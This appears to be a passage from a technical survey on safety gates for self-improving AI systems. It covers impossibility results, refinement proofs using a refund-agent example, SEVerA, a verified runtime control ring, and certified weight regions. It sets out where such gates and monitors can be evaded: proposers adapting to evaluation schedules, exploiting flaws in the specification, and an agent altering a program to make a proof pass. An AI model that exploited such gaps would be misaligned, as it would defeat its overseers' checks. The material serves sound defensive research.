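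An exact check of this kind is also slow. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers checkers that decide whether a program does something forbidden within $T$ steps. Any checker that is always right needs roughly $T$ steps on some program. That program runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong.

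Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right. Those that failed included one that simulated the program for half the limit and one that searched its code for the forbidden operation. A faster check can still be useful, but it must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

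For exact evaluation of an agent that deals with customers, Moser and colleagues also require a fixed number of turns, finite sets of actions and customer messages, a limit on computation per turn, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then calculate the exact average reward by going through every possible conversation. With only 10 possible customer messages per turn and 20 turns, there could be $10^{20}$ conversations. A real shop would have to test a sample and so lose the exact guarantee.

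Designers can exhaustively check a simplified model of the system. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) does this to verify that no action bypasses the safety check. It also compares the running system's records with the model, and it uses deliberately broken models to show that the method can detect violations. The guarantee covers the model only up to its stated size, and it applies to the real system only as far as the system matches the model.

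### Accepted updates that lower the true score

A program's true score counts the tasks it eventually completes correctly, and its bounded score counts only those it completes correctly within $T$ steps. A gate can be exactly right about the bounded score at every update and still let the system get worse. Moser and colleagues construct a sequence of programs for which this happens, and the smallest interesting case has four tasks.

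| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | correct, slow | correct, slow | correct, slow | correct, slow | 0 | 4 |
| $p_1$ | correct, fast | correct, slow | correct, slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| $p_2$ | correct, fast | correct, fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

A slow program waits $T + 1$ steps before answering, so the gate gives it no credit. The first update speeds up task 1 and breaks task 4, and the second speeds up task 2 and breaks task 3. The gate already counted both broken tasks as failures, so the bounded score rises from 0 to 1 to 2 and the gate accepts both updates, while the true score falls from 4 to 3 to 2. With $2k$ tasks, $k$ accepted updates can raise the bounded score from 0 to $k$ and lower the true score from $2k$ to $k$.

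No candidate here refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. In the shop, the slow version might be an agent that waits for a supplier's reply before answering a complaint. If the test conversations end after ten minutes, an update that makes the agent guess instead of waiting would score no worse, and might score better.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for routine updates and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. In the example, an evaluation with any limit long enough to include the delay would show that $p_0$ completes four tasks and $p_2$ only two. The shop would need to have kept $p_0$ to make the comparison and to be able to return to it.

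The longer limit is still finite, so anything that happens after it remains hidden. The shop may also use a worse agent for weeks between re-evaluations. A proposer might adapt to the schedule, and Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could then fall.

### From improvement to safety

The same argument applies to a gate meant to preserve a safety property. Suppose the incumbent obeys the shop's rule that no refund is issued before an identity check. The candidate runs the gate on itself, then issues a refund without the check if the gate approves it and does nothing if the gate rejects it. Approving the candidate therefore admits an unsafe program, but a rejected candidate does nothing, so the gate has blocked a safe one. No gate that always halts can therefore be both sound and complete for this rule over all programs.

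One of the two kinds of mistake is easier to detect than the other. A record of one unchecked refund proves that a program broke the rule, but a record without one doesn't prove that the program never will. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a program tests the even numbers in order and issues an unchecked refund only if it finds a counterexample. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. It would pass any test anyone could run today, but certifying it would require proving the conjecture.

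Some requirements have no general test that can confirm either compliance or violation. One example is that every customer must eventually get an answer. Answering one customer doesn't show that the next will be answered, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

A better search for violations doesn't remove the limit. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) considers a model that proposes possible exploits and a checker that tries each one. (In logic, $\Pi_1$ marks a claim about every case and $\Sigma_1$ a claim that some case exists.) Every reported exploit is real, but if the search has to stop at some point, it will report no exploit for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model is. A better model finds more flaws within the same budget, so it is worth using, but its failure to find a flaw doesn't prove that a program is safe.

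These are worst cases. To measure how often more ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe 24-instruction programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. This result is reassuring about accidental failures in very small programs, but it provides little evidence about a self-update loop, where the proposer is selected for getting candidates past the gate.

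### What the theorems leave open

A gate can be sound if we allow it to reject some good updates. A proof-based gate with a fixed, sound proof system is one example, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

A computer could list every pair of programs $(p,q)$ for which a proof of improvement exists by going through all possible proofs. It could not list exactly the pairs in which $q$ is better than $p$, because it would have to confirm that $J(p) = 0$ for incumbents that run forever, and no general method can confirm that a program will never halt. The provable pairs must therefore leave out some of the true ones. They leave out infinitely many, because if only finitely many were missing, a designer could complete the list by adding them by hand.

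The gap appears for safety even with a simple incumbent. For any sound gate that relies on checkable certificates, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and does the forbidden thing if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because finding it would make the program unsafe, and a sound gate never certifies an unsafe program. So the program searches forever and is safe, but the gate can never certify it. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the gate's checker, so a larger checker also fails to certify some safe programs.

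Rejecting that program would lose nothing useful, but in practice a gate may also reject useful updates, and it matters which ones. Pérez-Acle describes a gate that must admit every required program and no forbidden one, but need not classify the rest. The shop could have a gate that does this perfectly by requiring it to admit changes to greetings and delivery messages, written in a fixed format that cannot call any tools, and letting it reject everything else.

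If the admission rule is crude, the share of safe programs it rejects rises quickly with their size. Pérez-Acle tested, on every possible model of a given small size, a rule that admits only programs in which the forbidden operation never appears. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a related point against an earlier impossibility claim. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers care about particular programs, which they can write to be easy to verify. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. The reply is convincing for code written to be verified. In a self-update loop, the gate has to enforce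 that condition by rejecting candidates in any form it can't check.

Designers can also enforce a rule while the program runs. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider) studies which security policies can be enforced by monitoring or rewriting programs. The shop's refund tool could refuse any call that doesn't follow a successful identity check. The gate then wouldn't have to predict whether a candidate will ever attempt an unchecked refund, because the attempt would fail. Someone would still have to make sure that the tool is correct, that no update can alter it, and that there is no other way to pay out money.

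Human review lies outside the theorems because Moser and colleagues don't model a person as a program that always halts. Reviewers can still miss a flaw, or approve an update after reading only the proposer's summary. If a reviewer mechanically follows a written checklist, that procedure is a computation and the theorems apply to it. Human review can add something if the reviewer has information or judgement that the automatic gate lacks, but whether reviewers do is an empirical question.

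### Broader claims of impossibility

Some researchers argue that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will remain safe after its next self-modification, and that a safety certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. They also argue that a second AI system can't solve the problem, because an adequate supervisor would have to be as general as the system it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own.

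Suppose a system rewrites itself by a rule $\Phi$, which turns program $x$ into $\Phi(x)$. For some rules $\Phi$, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). But a gate usually starts with a current program that the operator already has reason to think is safe, which can make the question easy.

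Suppose $\Phi$ turns every program into an unsafe one. Every update to a safe incumbent then destroys safety, so a gate that rejects every update to a safe incumbent is always right. It remains undecidable whether an arbitrary program $x$ has the same safety status as $\Phi(x)$, but only because it is undecidable whether $x$ is safe. The general theorem therefore does not imply the claim about safe incumbents without further assumptions about $\Phi$.

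A system can also preserve a safety property while it keeps changing. For example, if a protected refund tool enforces the identity rule and is the only way to issue refunds, the rest of the agent can change indefinitely, because one proof about the tool covers every later version. This restricts what updates may do but leaves the agent free to learn new tasks and improve at old ones.

The argument about supervisors has a similar gap. A small, fixed program can check a proof about a much larger one, because checking a proof doesn't require the ability to find it. Such a checker can't certify every safe update, but it doesn't need to be as general as the system it checks.

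The broader argument is strongest against gates that judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of test inputs. If those inputs are known in advance, one can construct a series of updates that each pass every test but break the rule on some other input. Adding tests at each update doesn't help if the next candidate can be designed around them. A gate that analyses code or checks proofs can avoid this problem, but tests are often the only available check on changes to a large model's weights.

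## Checking that new code refines its specification

A gate that checks code needs an exact statement of what the new version must preserve. Software engineers often state this requirement as *refinement*. A new version refines a specification if the specification allows everything the new version can do.

### Two definitions

Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, represent a run of a system as a sequence of states, which they call a behaviour and others call a trace. A candidate $C$ refines a specification $S$ if $S$ allows every externally visible behaviour of $C$:

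$$\mathrm{Beh}(C) \subseteq \mathrm{Beh}(S)$$

A program can refine its specification even if their internal details differ. The specification might describe a queue as a list of waiting items while the program keeps them in an array, and the program may take extra internal steps that can't be observed from outside.

Inclusion ensures that the candidate keeps every safety property of single runs that the specification has, where a safety property is a rule that some bad event never happens. For example, if the specification forbids refunds before an identity check, no run of the candidate can contain one, because the specification would have to allow that run too. Once someone has shown that the specification forbids such refunds, a proof of refinement is enough for each later version. Small losses can't build up, as they can when a gate tolerates a slightly higher error rate at every update,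 because anything that refines a refinement of $S$ also refines $S$.

For a single function, engineers write the specification as a contract. The precondition is what the caller must make sure of before the call, and the postcondition is what the function guarantees in return. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, ask when one type of software object can stand in for another without breaking the programs that use it. The replacement must accept every call that the original accepts, and guarantee at least as much:

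$$pre_S \Rightarrow pre_C \qquad\qquad post_C \Rightarrow post_S$$

Their example is a stack that stands in for a bag. Under its contract, a bag may return any element it holds. A stack always returns the newest one, which the bag's contract allows, so a program written for bags still works.

The rule for preconditions can mislead a designer. Suppose the shop makes "the customer has passed an identity check" a precondition of its refund function. A new function with no precondition satisfies both rules, but it pays anyone who asks. The precondition made the caller responsible for the check, so the rules allow a replacement that doesn't require it. Liskov and Wing also use *invariants*, which must hold in every state, and constraints on how a state may change over time. The shop should write its rule as the invariant that each refund already paid has a successful identity check on record.

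### The refund rule as a state machine

The shop can also write the rule as a state machine with two states per conversation.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Message, or failed customer lookup | Unverified |
| Unverified | Successful customer lookup | Verified |
| Verified | Message, lookup or refund | Verified |

The table has no row for a refund in the unverified state, so no allowed conversation contains one.

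Suppose the incumbent looks customers up by email only. One candidate also asks for a name and zip code if the email matches nobody, and looks those up. Its code has five internal states: greeting, waiting for an email, waiting for a name and zip code, matched, and refund sent. To prove that it refines the specification, we map the first three to "unverified" and the last two to "verified", then check the code's transitions. The code enters "matched" only on a successful lookup, and sends a refund only after that. Each step of the code corresponds to a row of the table, so the candidate passes.

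A *refinement mapping* is a function from the candidate's states to the specification's. It preserves whatever is visible, maps starting states to starting states, and maps each step of the candidate to a step the specification allows or to no change. A *simulation relation* is slightly looser, because one state of the candidate may correspond to several states of the specification. Every step the candidate can take from a state must have a matching step from each corresponding state. Either method lets us prove a claim about whole conversations, of which there may be infinitely many, by checking single steps.

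The earlier edit that accepts an order number as proof of identity fails on a two-step trace:

1. The customer sends an order number. The specification stays in "unverified".
2. The agent calls the refund tool. The specification has no such step.

Mapping the code's "order number accepted" state to "verified" doesn't help, because the specification enters that state only after a successful lookup. No other proof could succeed either, since the specification doesn't allow this conversation. The gate can return the trace to the proposer as the reason for the rejection.

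A missing mapping, unlike a counterexample, doesn't show that a candidate is wrong. Abadi and Lamport give cases where refinement holds but no mapping exists. In one, both systems display ten arbitrary values, but the specification chooses all ten at the start while the program chooses each as it displays it. Their outputs look the same, but the program's early states don't contain the choices that the specification has already made. Engineers can fix this by adding a *prophecy variable* to the program, which predicts a later choice without affecting what the program does. A *history variable* records past events that the program no longer stores. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (2017) explains that a proof needs a prophecy variable when the specification makes decisions earlier than it has to, and a history variable when the specification keeps past events longer than it has to. Abadi and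 Lamport prove that, under three technical conditions, adding such variables always makes a mapping possible if refinement holds. Engineers can also match steps backwards from the end of a run, which *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* (2026) describes as an alternative to prophecy variables.

### The old version as the specification

The candidate with the name-and-zip route refines the specification but not the incumbent, because it can pay a refund after a failed email lookup and the incumbent never does. A gate that required each candidate to refine the incumbent would reject this harmless improvement. Under such a gate, the set of things the agent can do could shrink but never grow. Like a non-inferiority test, the gate would also let the incumbent's faults through.

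Comparing versions is still useful when an edit isn't supposed to change the program's behavior. Godlin and Strichman (*Regression verification*, 2013) study how to prove that two successive versions of a program are equivalent. They argue that this is often easier than verifying one version from scratch, because nobody has to specify what the program should do, the problem splits naturally into smaller ones, and an automatic invariant handles most loops and recursive functions.

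An earlier proposal by Strichman and Godlin, also titled *Regression Verification*, describes how a tool for C programs could do this. The user lists pairs of expressions, one from each version, that must always take the same values. The tool merges the two programs into one and searches, up to a set number of loop iterations, for an input that makes a pair differ. If a function hasn't changed, the tool ignores its contents and assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs. This is meant to make the work depend on the size of the edit instead of the program. Editing a function weakens this shortcut, because the tool can no longer treat its callers as unchanged.

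When the tool finds a difference, a person decides whether it is a bug or an intended change. One edit can produce exponentially many differences, so Strichman and Godlin planned to let users describe the permitted changes in general terms. In a self-update loop, that description would be a specification, and a proposer that wrote it could permit its own mistakes. The shop could automatically approve a tidier or faster version of its harness code if it passes an equivalence check, and check edits that change behaviour against the written rule.

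### Properties that refinement can lose

An agent that never answers anyone refines the shop's state machine, because it never pays an unchecked refund. Abadi and Lamport model a stopped system as one that repeats its last state forever, and their state machines always allow this, so a specification needs an additional condition to require progress. Liskov and Wing leave progress out of their definition.

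Refinement mappings do give some protection once the specification covers stopping. *Eternity variables to prove simulation of specifications* notes that a program with such a mapping can stop only where the specification allows it to, so the shop could forbid the agent to stop while a customer is waiting. The shop could also require that every customer get an answer within ten minutes. This deadline is a safety property, since a recording of ten minutes without an answer would prove a violation, and refinement preserves it.

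Some confidentiality rules fail for a different reason. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) shows that policies such as secure information flow, which it calls *hyperproperties*, concern a whole set of runs and can't be expressed as a condition on each run alone. Refinement removes runs from the set, and Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out that this can make a secure system insecure.

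For example, suppose the specification lets the agent reply to a failed lookup with either "We found no match" or "Please try again later", whether or not the email belongs to a customer, so the reply doesn't reveal which is true. A candidate might always send the first message when the email has no account, and the second when it has one but the zip code is wrong. The specification allows each of these conversations, but an outsider can now find out who is a customer.

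The shop can prevent this by specifying one fixed reply. Its rule is then that two conversations must get the same reply if they differ only in whether the account exists. A single pair of conversations can prove a violation, and removing runs can't create a new pair. *Verification of Hyperproperties* (2014), a project report on the research site CPS-VO, states that refinement preserves safety hyperproperties like this one.

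Refinement may not preserve averages either. If the specification allows both quick and slow replies, a candidate that always replies slowly refines it but raises the average waiting time. Clarkson and Schneider's abstract lists service-level agreements among the hyperproperties.

### Proofs supplied by the proposer

A gate can check a proof supplied with the new code instead of finding one itself. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes how a computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The supplier attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. The recipient then uses the code to compute a logical formula that is true only if the code is safe, and checks that the attached proof establishes that formula. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit,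 either the check fails or the program is still safe.

In a self-update loop, the proposer is the supplier and the gate is the recipient. Checking the proof is quick, and the approved code needs no further checks while it runs. The operator has to trust the checking program and the policy, but not the proposer.

Such a proof establishes only what the policy requires. In one of Necula's case studies, a supplier provides a hand-optimised assembly function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and returns an integer, but not that the integer is the correct total.

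### SEVerA

*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends contracts to agents that call language models. A language model called the *planner* writes candidate agents in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The user supplies a specification that the agent must meet on every valid input, and a score to maximise while meeting that specification.

The verifier can't prove much about what a large model will output, so every call to a model has its own contract. The planner writes the contract and a *fallback*, a short program with no learned parts, and the verifier proves that the fallback meets the contract. A call then runs as follows:

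1. A prompting program builds the input, and the model produces an output.
2. A checker evaluates the postcondition on that output. If it holds, the call returns the output.
3. If not, the next prompt includes the conditions that failed, and the model tries again. The experiments allow five attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, the fallback supplies the answer.

Whatever the call returns has either passed the check or come from the fallback, so it satisfies the postcondition. Let $g_\theta$ be the wrapped call when the model has weights $\theta$, and let $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ be the contract's precondition and postcondition. Then

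$$\forall \theta \;\; \forall x: \quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, g_\theta(x)).$$

This argument uses no facts about the weights, so it holds for every setting of them. The verifier then proves that the whole agent meets the user's specification, using only the contracts of the calls inside it. Training can therefore change the weights without invalidating the proof. The guarantee covers only what the wrapped call returns, not what the new weights have learned or how they would behave outside the wrapper.

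In one test task, an agent receives a Dafny program and must add the annotations that the verifier needs to prove it correct. The contract requires the output to be a valid program that differs from the input only by added annotations. The fallback returns the input unchanged, which satisfies the contract but usually doesn't complete the task.

If the planner chooses a poor contract, an unsafe agent still can't get through, because the verifier must derive the user's specification from that contract. Either the proof will fail or the agent will be safe but useless. The verifier also rejects any program it can't verify within a time limit, so the gate loses some good candidates, as every sound gate of this kind must. The system adds the programs that pass to a pool, trains their weights where it has access to them, and returns the highest-scoring program after ten rounds.

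The table shows the share of test tasks that each method completed, with the share of violations in brackets. "Unconstrained search" is SEVerA without the user's specification. The last column shows how often the fallback produced the final output.

| Benchmark | Best existing method | Unconstrained search | SEVerA | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) | 5.1% |
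| DafnyBench | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) | 7.9% |
| τ²-Bench retail | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) | 15.6% |
| τ²-Bench airline | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) | 21.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% (2.1%) | – | 66.0% (0%) | 2.1% |

The first two benchmarks are annotation tasks, and the GSM-Symbolic task is to write formulas that solve school mathematics problems. In a further test, the task was to find formulas that fit noisy data while staying within known bounds. SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of the 35 problems. Programs from two existing methods broke the bounds on about 63% and 31–34% of the problems.

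The τ²-Bench results are the closest to the shop's case. Without any constraints, the small open model Qwen3-8B broke the policy in 76% of retail conversations. Agent-C, which Kamath and colleagues built to check each tool call against a formal policy, had already cut violations to zero with the same model. SEVerA uses Agent-C's checker as its specification, so its contribution here is that the agent completes more requests. The 13-point gain on the airline tasks amounts to about five tasks, because only about 40 were available for testing. Nearly half the requests in both domains still failed.

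The theorem predicts these zero counts, because the experiments count violations against the same specification that the agents enforce. The counts are good evidence that the software works as designed, but they could not reveal a mistake in the specification.

The evidence on retraining is narrower than the theorem. Banerjee and colleagues tuned a language model only on GSM-Symbolic, where accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.0% and violations stayed at zero. They could not tune the annotation agents because those ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights were not accessible, and they did not train on τ²-Bench because its conversations were too long for training to be practical.

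### A machine-checked release gate

SEVerA proves facts about the agent program itself, whereas *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, published in July 2026, checks a small model of a *runtime*, the software that carries out an agent's actions. When the agent proposes an action, one component scores its risk, and another, called the control ring, allows or blocks the action based on that score. For each action it allows, the ring issues a signed token that can be used only once and only for that action. Tools do not run without a token. In the shop, the refund tool would not run unless the ring had approved the call, no matter how the agent had rewritten its prompts.

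The checked model covers how the ring, tokens, tools and supervisor interact. A program visits all 291 states the model can reach and confirms three rules: no action happens without a valid token, no action happens after a supervisor has paused or stopped the agent, and no token works twice. When the developer deliberately broke each rule in turn, the program found the shortest violation, which took four, eight and five steps respectively. The paper's summary table lists this check for all six of the runtime's core rules, but the paper describes it as covering only these three.

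Nobody has proved that the running code refines this model. The developer tests whether it does by replaying recorded runs through the model and blocking a release if the model rejects any of them. In one trial, the model accepted a million synthetic legal runs and rejected a hand-made one that bypassed the ring. This is good evidence that the model isn't too strict but weak evidence about the code, which might still bypass the ring in a situation that no recording contains.

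The model also leaves out the learned component that scores risk. If that component rates a fraudulent refund as low-risk, the ring issues a valid token, the tool pays the refund, and all three rules still hold.

The runtime does use its current policy as the standard for changes to that policy. It may tighten a rule automatically if the change passes the tests, but a person must approve any loosening. In a demonstration, it lowered the risk-score threshold for notifications from 0.80 to 0.59 without human approval. Proposed edits can't change the gate because their format has no way to refer to the components that evaluate them. The drawback is that an unattended system can only become more cautious. If the shop's agent tightened its refund rules after a wave of fraud, honest customers would have to wait for someone to relax them.

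A later release also lets the runtime adopt changes that improve its performance. The gate accepts a change only if it produces a strict, verified gain on fresh tests, passes an attack test, and can be reversed in one step. The developer checked the gate's decisions for all 72 combinations of inputs in the model. This shows that the gate decides correctly if its inputs are true, but not that a reported gain is real. In a single run on real hardware, the loop raised a small model's accuracy on held-out questions from 20% to 70%. It rejected one candidate that only reported higher confidence and another that was less accurate.

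The core rules stayed unchanged through six further releases, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests. This is an encouraging sign that the method is practical, although the developer wrote the runtime and the tests and graded the results.

### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a correct proof may establish the wrong property. For example, the shop's two-state machine lets a customer pass the identity check as herself and then get a refund on someone else's order, because it records only that a check succeeded, not whose identity the agent confirmed. A candidate that issued such refunds would still pass with a correct proof.

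The rule's meaning also depends on the tools it mentions. If someone changed the lookup tool to accept order numbers, the order-number edit would satisfy the unchanged specification. The definitions of such tools therefore belong in the protected layer with the rule.

SEVerA, by Banerjee and colleagues, similarly assumes that the contracts and axioms for the supplied library functions are correct, and that the Dafny-to-Python translator, which produces the code that runs, is sound. Earlier checkers for the annotation task compared programs as text and missed agents that had altered a variable's starting value to make the proof go through. The newer checker compares the programs' syntactic structure.

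Writing a complete specification is seldom realistic. Strichman and Godlin observe that describing what code should do is often as hard as writing it, and that programmers in industry rarely go beyond simple assertions. One response is to specify much less, as SEVerA does by putting only the minimum requirements into the specification and leaving everything else to the score. A reviewer can read a one-page rule about refunds far more carefully than a description of good customer service. The shop must then rely on tests for everything the rule doesn't cover, including whether the agent is polite or gives correct advice.

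Designers can also test the specification, much as *Falsifiable Release Gates* tests its checker with broken models. The shop would write conversations that the rule should forbid, such as one with a refund on another customer's order, and check that the state machine rejects them. These tests find only the faults that someone thinks to look for.

A comparison with the incumbent can expose faults that nobody anticipated. If the tool reports that the candidate pays refunds in conversations where the incumbent refused them, a person reading one of those conversations may notice that the order belongs to someone else. To keep the number of reports manageable, the gate could require this review only for edits that change which refunds the agent pays.

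Unlike an unlucky test result, a fault in the specification affects every update until someone finds it, and a proposer rewarded for getting edits accepted may find it first. Once people know about the fault, they can correct it in one place. They then have to recheck the incumbent as well as new candidates, because the incumbent's proof covers only the old wording.

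## Certified regions for changes to weights

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, often millions at once, but not the program's steps, so there are no changed steps for a refinement proof to compare. SEVerA avoids this difficulty by proving facts that hold for any weights, but those facts cover only what its wrapped calls return. A gate meant to protect the model's own behaviour needs a proof about the weights themselves.

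Designers can certify a whole region of weight settings in advance by proving that every setting in it has the required property. The gate then only has to check that a candidate's weights lie inside the region, whatever data or training method produced them. Proving each candidate safe separately would be slow, because training produces new weights at every step.

Finding and freezing the weights responsible for safety would be simpler than certifying a region, but it may not be enough. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports preliminary results in which freezing a fraction of the weights did not adequately preserve safety. The paper suggests this is because a model's safety training is spread over many directions in weight space, so training the remaining weights can still overwrite it.

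### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call a certified region a *locally invariant domain*. Let $\theta$ be the incumbent's weights, and let $\phi(\theta, x, y)$ measure how badly the model does on input $x$ when the right answer is $y$. A domain $T$ is a connected set of weight settings that contains $\theta$ and satisfies

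$$\forall \theta' \in T: \quad \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \le \delta.$$

The expectation is an average over the data that the task produces, and $\delta$ is a fixed limit. The incumbent must meet the limit too, so this method can't repair an unsafe model. The set containing only $\theta$ qualifies but permits no updates, so the designer looks for a large region.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w \cdot x$. The incumbent has $w = 1$, the only input is $x = 2$, and the output must not exceed 3, so every $w$ up to 1.5 is safe. If training proposes 1.8, the gate changes it to 1.5, the nearest safe value, a step called *projection*. Projection can keep part of an update that an ordinary gate would reject, but the projected version may no longer be an improvement.

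With more weights, the safe region becomes harder to describe. If the output is $v \cdot w \cdot x$ and both weights are positive, the rule becomes $v \cdot w \le 1.5$, and the region has a curved edge. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. Projection then moves each weight that is out of range to its nearest limit.

Starting from $v = w = 1$, one safe box allows $v$ to rise to 1.5 but holds $w$ at 1. Another allows both to rise to 1.22. An update to $v = 1.4$ and $w = 1.05$ is safe, because the product is 1.47, but it lies outside both boxes. The gate is sound but incomplete, and the choice of box determines which safe updates it rejects.

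### Finding a large box

To certify a box, the gate needs a bound on the worst result that any setting inside it could produce. *Interval bound propagation* calculates this bound by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1 and 1.5 and its input is 2, their product lies between 2 and 3. Each layer passes its ranges to the next until they reach the output. For a classifier, the worst case combines the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer still has the highest score, every setting in the box classifies that example correctly. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

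The ranges never leave out a possible output, but they can include impossible ones. Suppose a hidden value $h$ lies between 1 and 2, and the network later subtracts one copy of $h$ from another. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1. Such errors grow as networks get deeper and wider, so a gate may reject a large safe box because it can't prove the box is safe.

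The search for a box $T(\alpha)$ with limits $\alpha$ uses the function

$$L(\alpha, \lambda) = |T(\alpha)| + \lambda\Big(\delta - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}\big(T(\alpha), x_i, y_i\big)\Big),$$

where $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box and $\phi_{\mathrm{IBP}}$ is the worst-case score from the interval calculation. The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price for exceeding the limit. The algorithm alternates between changing the box to increase $L$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while the worst case is over the limit and so pushes the box to shrink. This is a *primal-dual* search. It needs a smooth score, so it uses the probability given to the right answer as a stand-in for accuracy. A separate calculation then checks the finished box against actual accuracy, so a poor search can waste time but can't produce a false certificate.

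The check uses a finite number of examples $N$, which adds a statistical error. For a score between 0 and 1, confidence $1 - \beta$ requires the worst-case average on the examples to be at most

$$\delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the worst-case rate on the examples must be 6.1% or less. The examples must be drawn at random and must not have been used to choose the box.

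This risk of a wrong certificate arises once per box instead of once per update, because the bound covers every setting of the weights inside the box. Small losses also can't build up over many updates, because the weights stay in the same box. Both advantages last only while the data distribution stays the same.

After the model learns a new task, the gate computes a box for that task and keeps only its overlap with the earlier boxes. If one task allows $w$ from 0.5 to 1.5 and another from 1.2 to 2, the overlap runs from 1.2 to 1.5, and any weight in it meets both limits. The overlap can only shrink, and learning stops if it becomes empty. An operator who has kept examples from the old tasks can compute a new box around the current weights instead.

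### Tests on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues divided the MNIST handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each and trained a small network on each task in turn. In the hardest version, where the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far, every method lost accuracy as the tasks accumulated. The certified method did about as well as the uncertified ones and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks.

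That protection can leave little room to learn. In a two-task version of the hardest test, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task when confined to an ordinary box. Freezing 5% of the weights before the search, chosen for their importance to the old task, raised this to about 39%. Freezing 82.5% of them, chosen with the help of sample data from the second task, raised it to 73%. Results varied widely between runs, but advance knowledge of the next task clearly helped. A self-updating agent will often lack that knowledge. A larger box also does not always allow more learning. On MNIST, the boxes that allowed the most learning appeared early in the search, which then kept widening the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output.

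The computing time was modest at this scale. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds for the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the experimenters started with a pre-trained network and updated only its final classifier after the first task. The certified method was more accurate than the uncertified methods at telling animals from other objects, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the uncertified methods achieved. Learning to distinguish a growing number of classes remained very hard for every method.

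The text experiments also left most of the model unchanged. Five language models turned each text into a list of numbers, and a single trainable layer classified it as hateful or not. The experimenters trained this layer on one dataset, certified a minimum accuracy there, and fine-tuned it on five others. They obtained non-trivial guarantees for every combination of model and dataset, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data. A sentiment classifier that moved from English to other languages gave similar results. Its results roughly matched those of *elastic weight consolidation*, a standard method that penalises changes to weights important for an old task without providing guarantees.

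These results are evidence about small classifiers, since the weights of the language models never changed. Loose bounds make it hard to extend the method to deep networks. The ranges on early layers' weights carry through every later layer, so the search may leave the early layers with almost no freedom to change.

The certified property is also weak as a safety rule. An average accuracy of 95% on identity decisions would allow the shop to get 5% of them wrong, and those errors could include accepting every impostor.

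### Forbidden actions in small worlds

A stricter property is that an agent never takes a forbidden action. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) certifies this for agents in simple grid worlds. An action is labelled unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to harm at the next step. The method lists every state with at least one unsafe action, then looks for a box of weights throughout which the agent's top choice is safe in every listed state.

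The agent's top choice doesn't change smoothly with its weights, so the search uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. If a state has $k$ safe actions and their total exceeds $k/(k+1)$, the most likely action must be safe. For example, if two safe actions have a total above 2/3, at least one has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so it excludes some safe settings.

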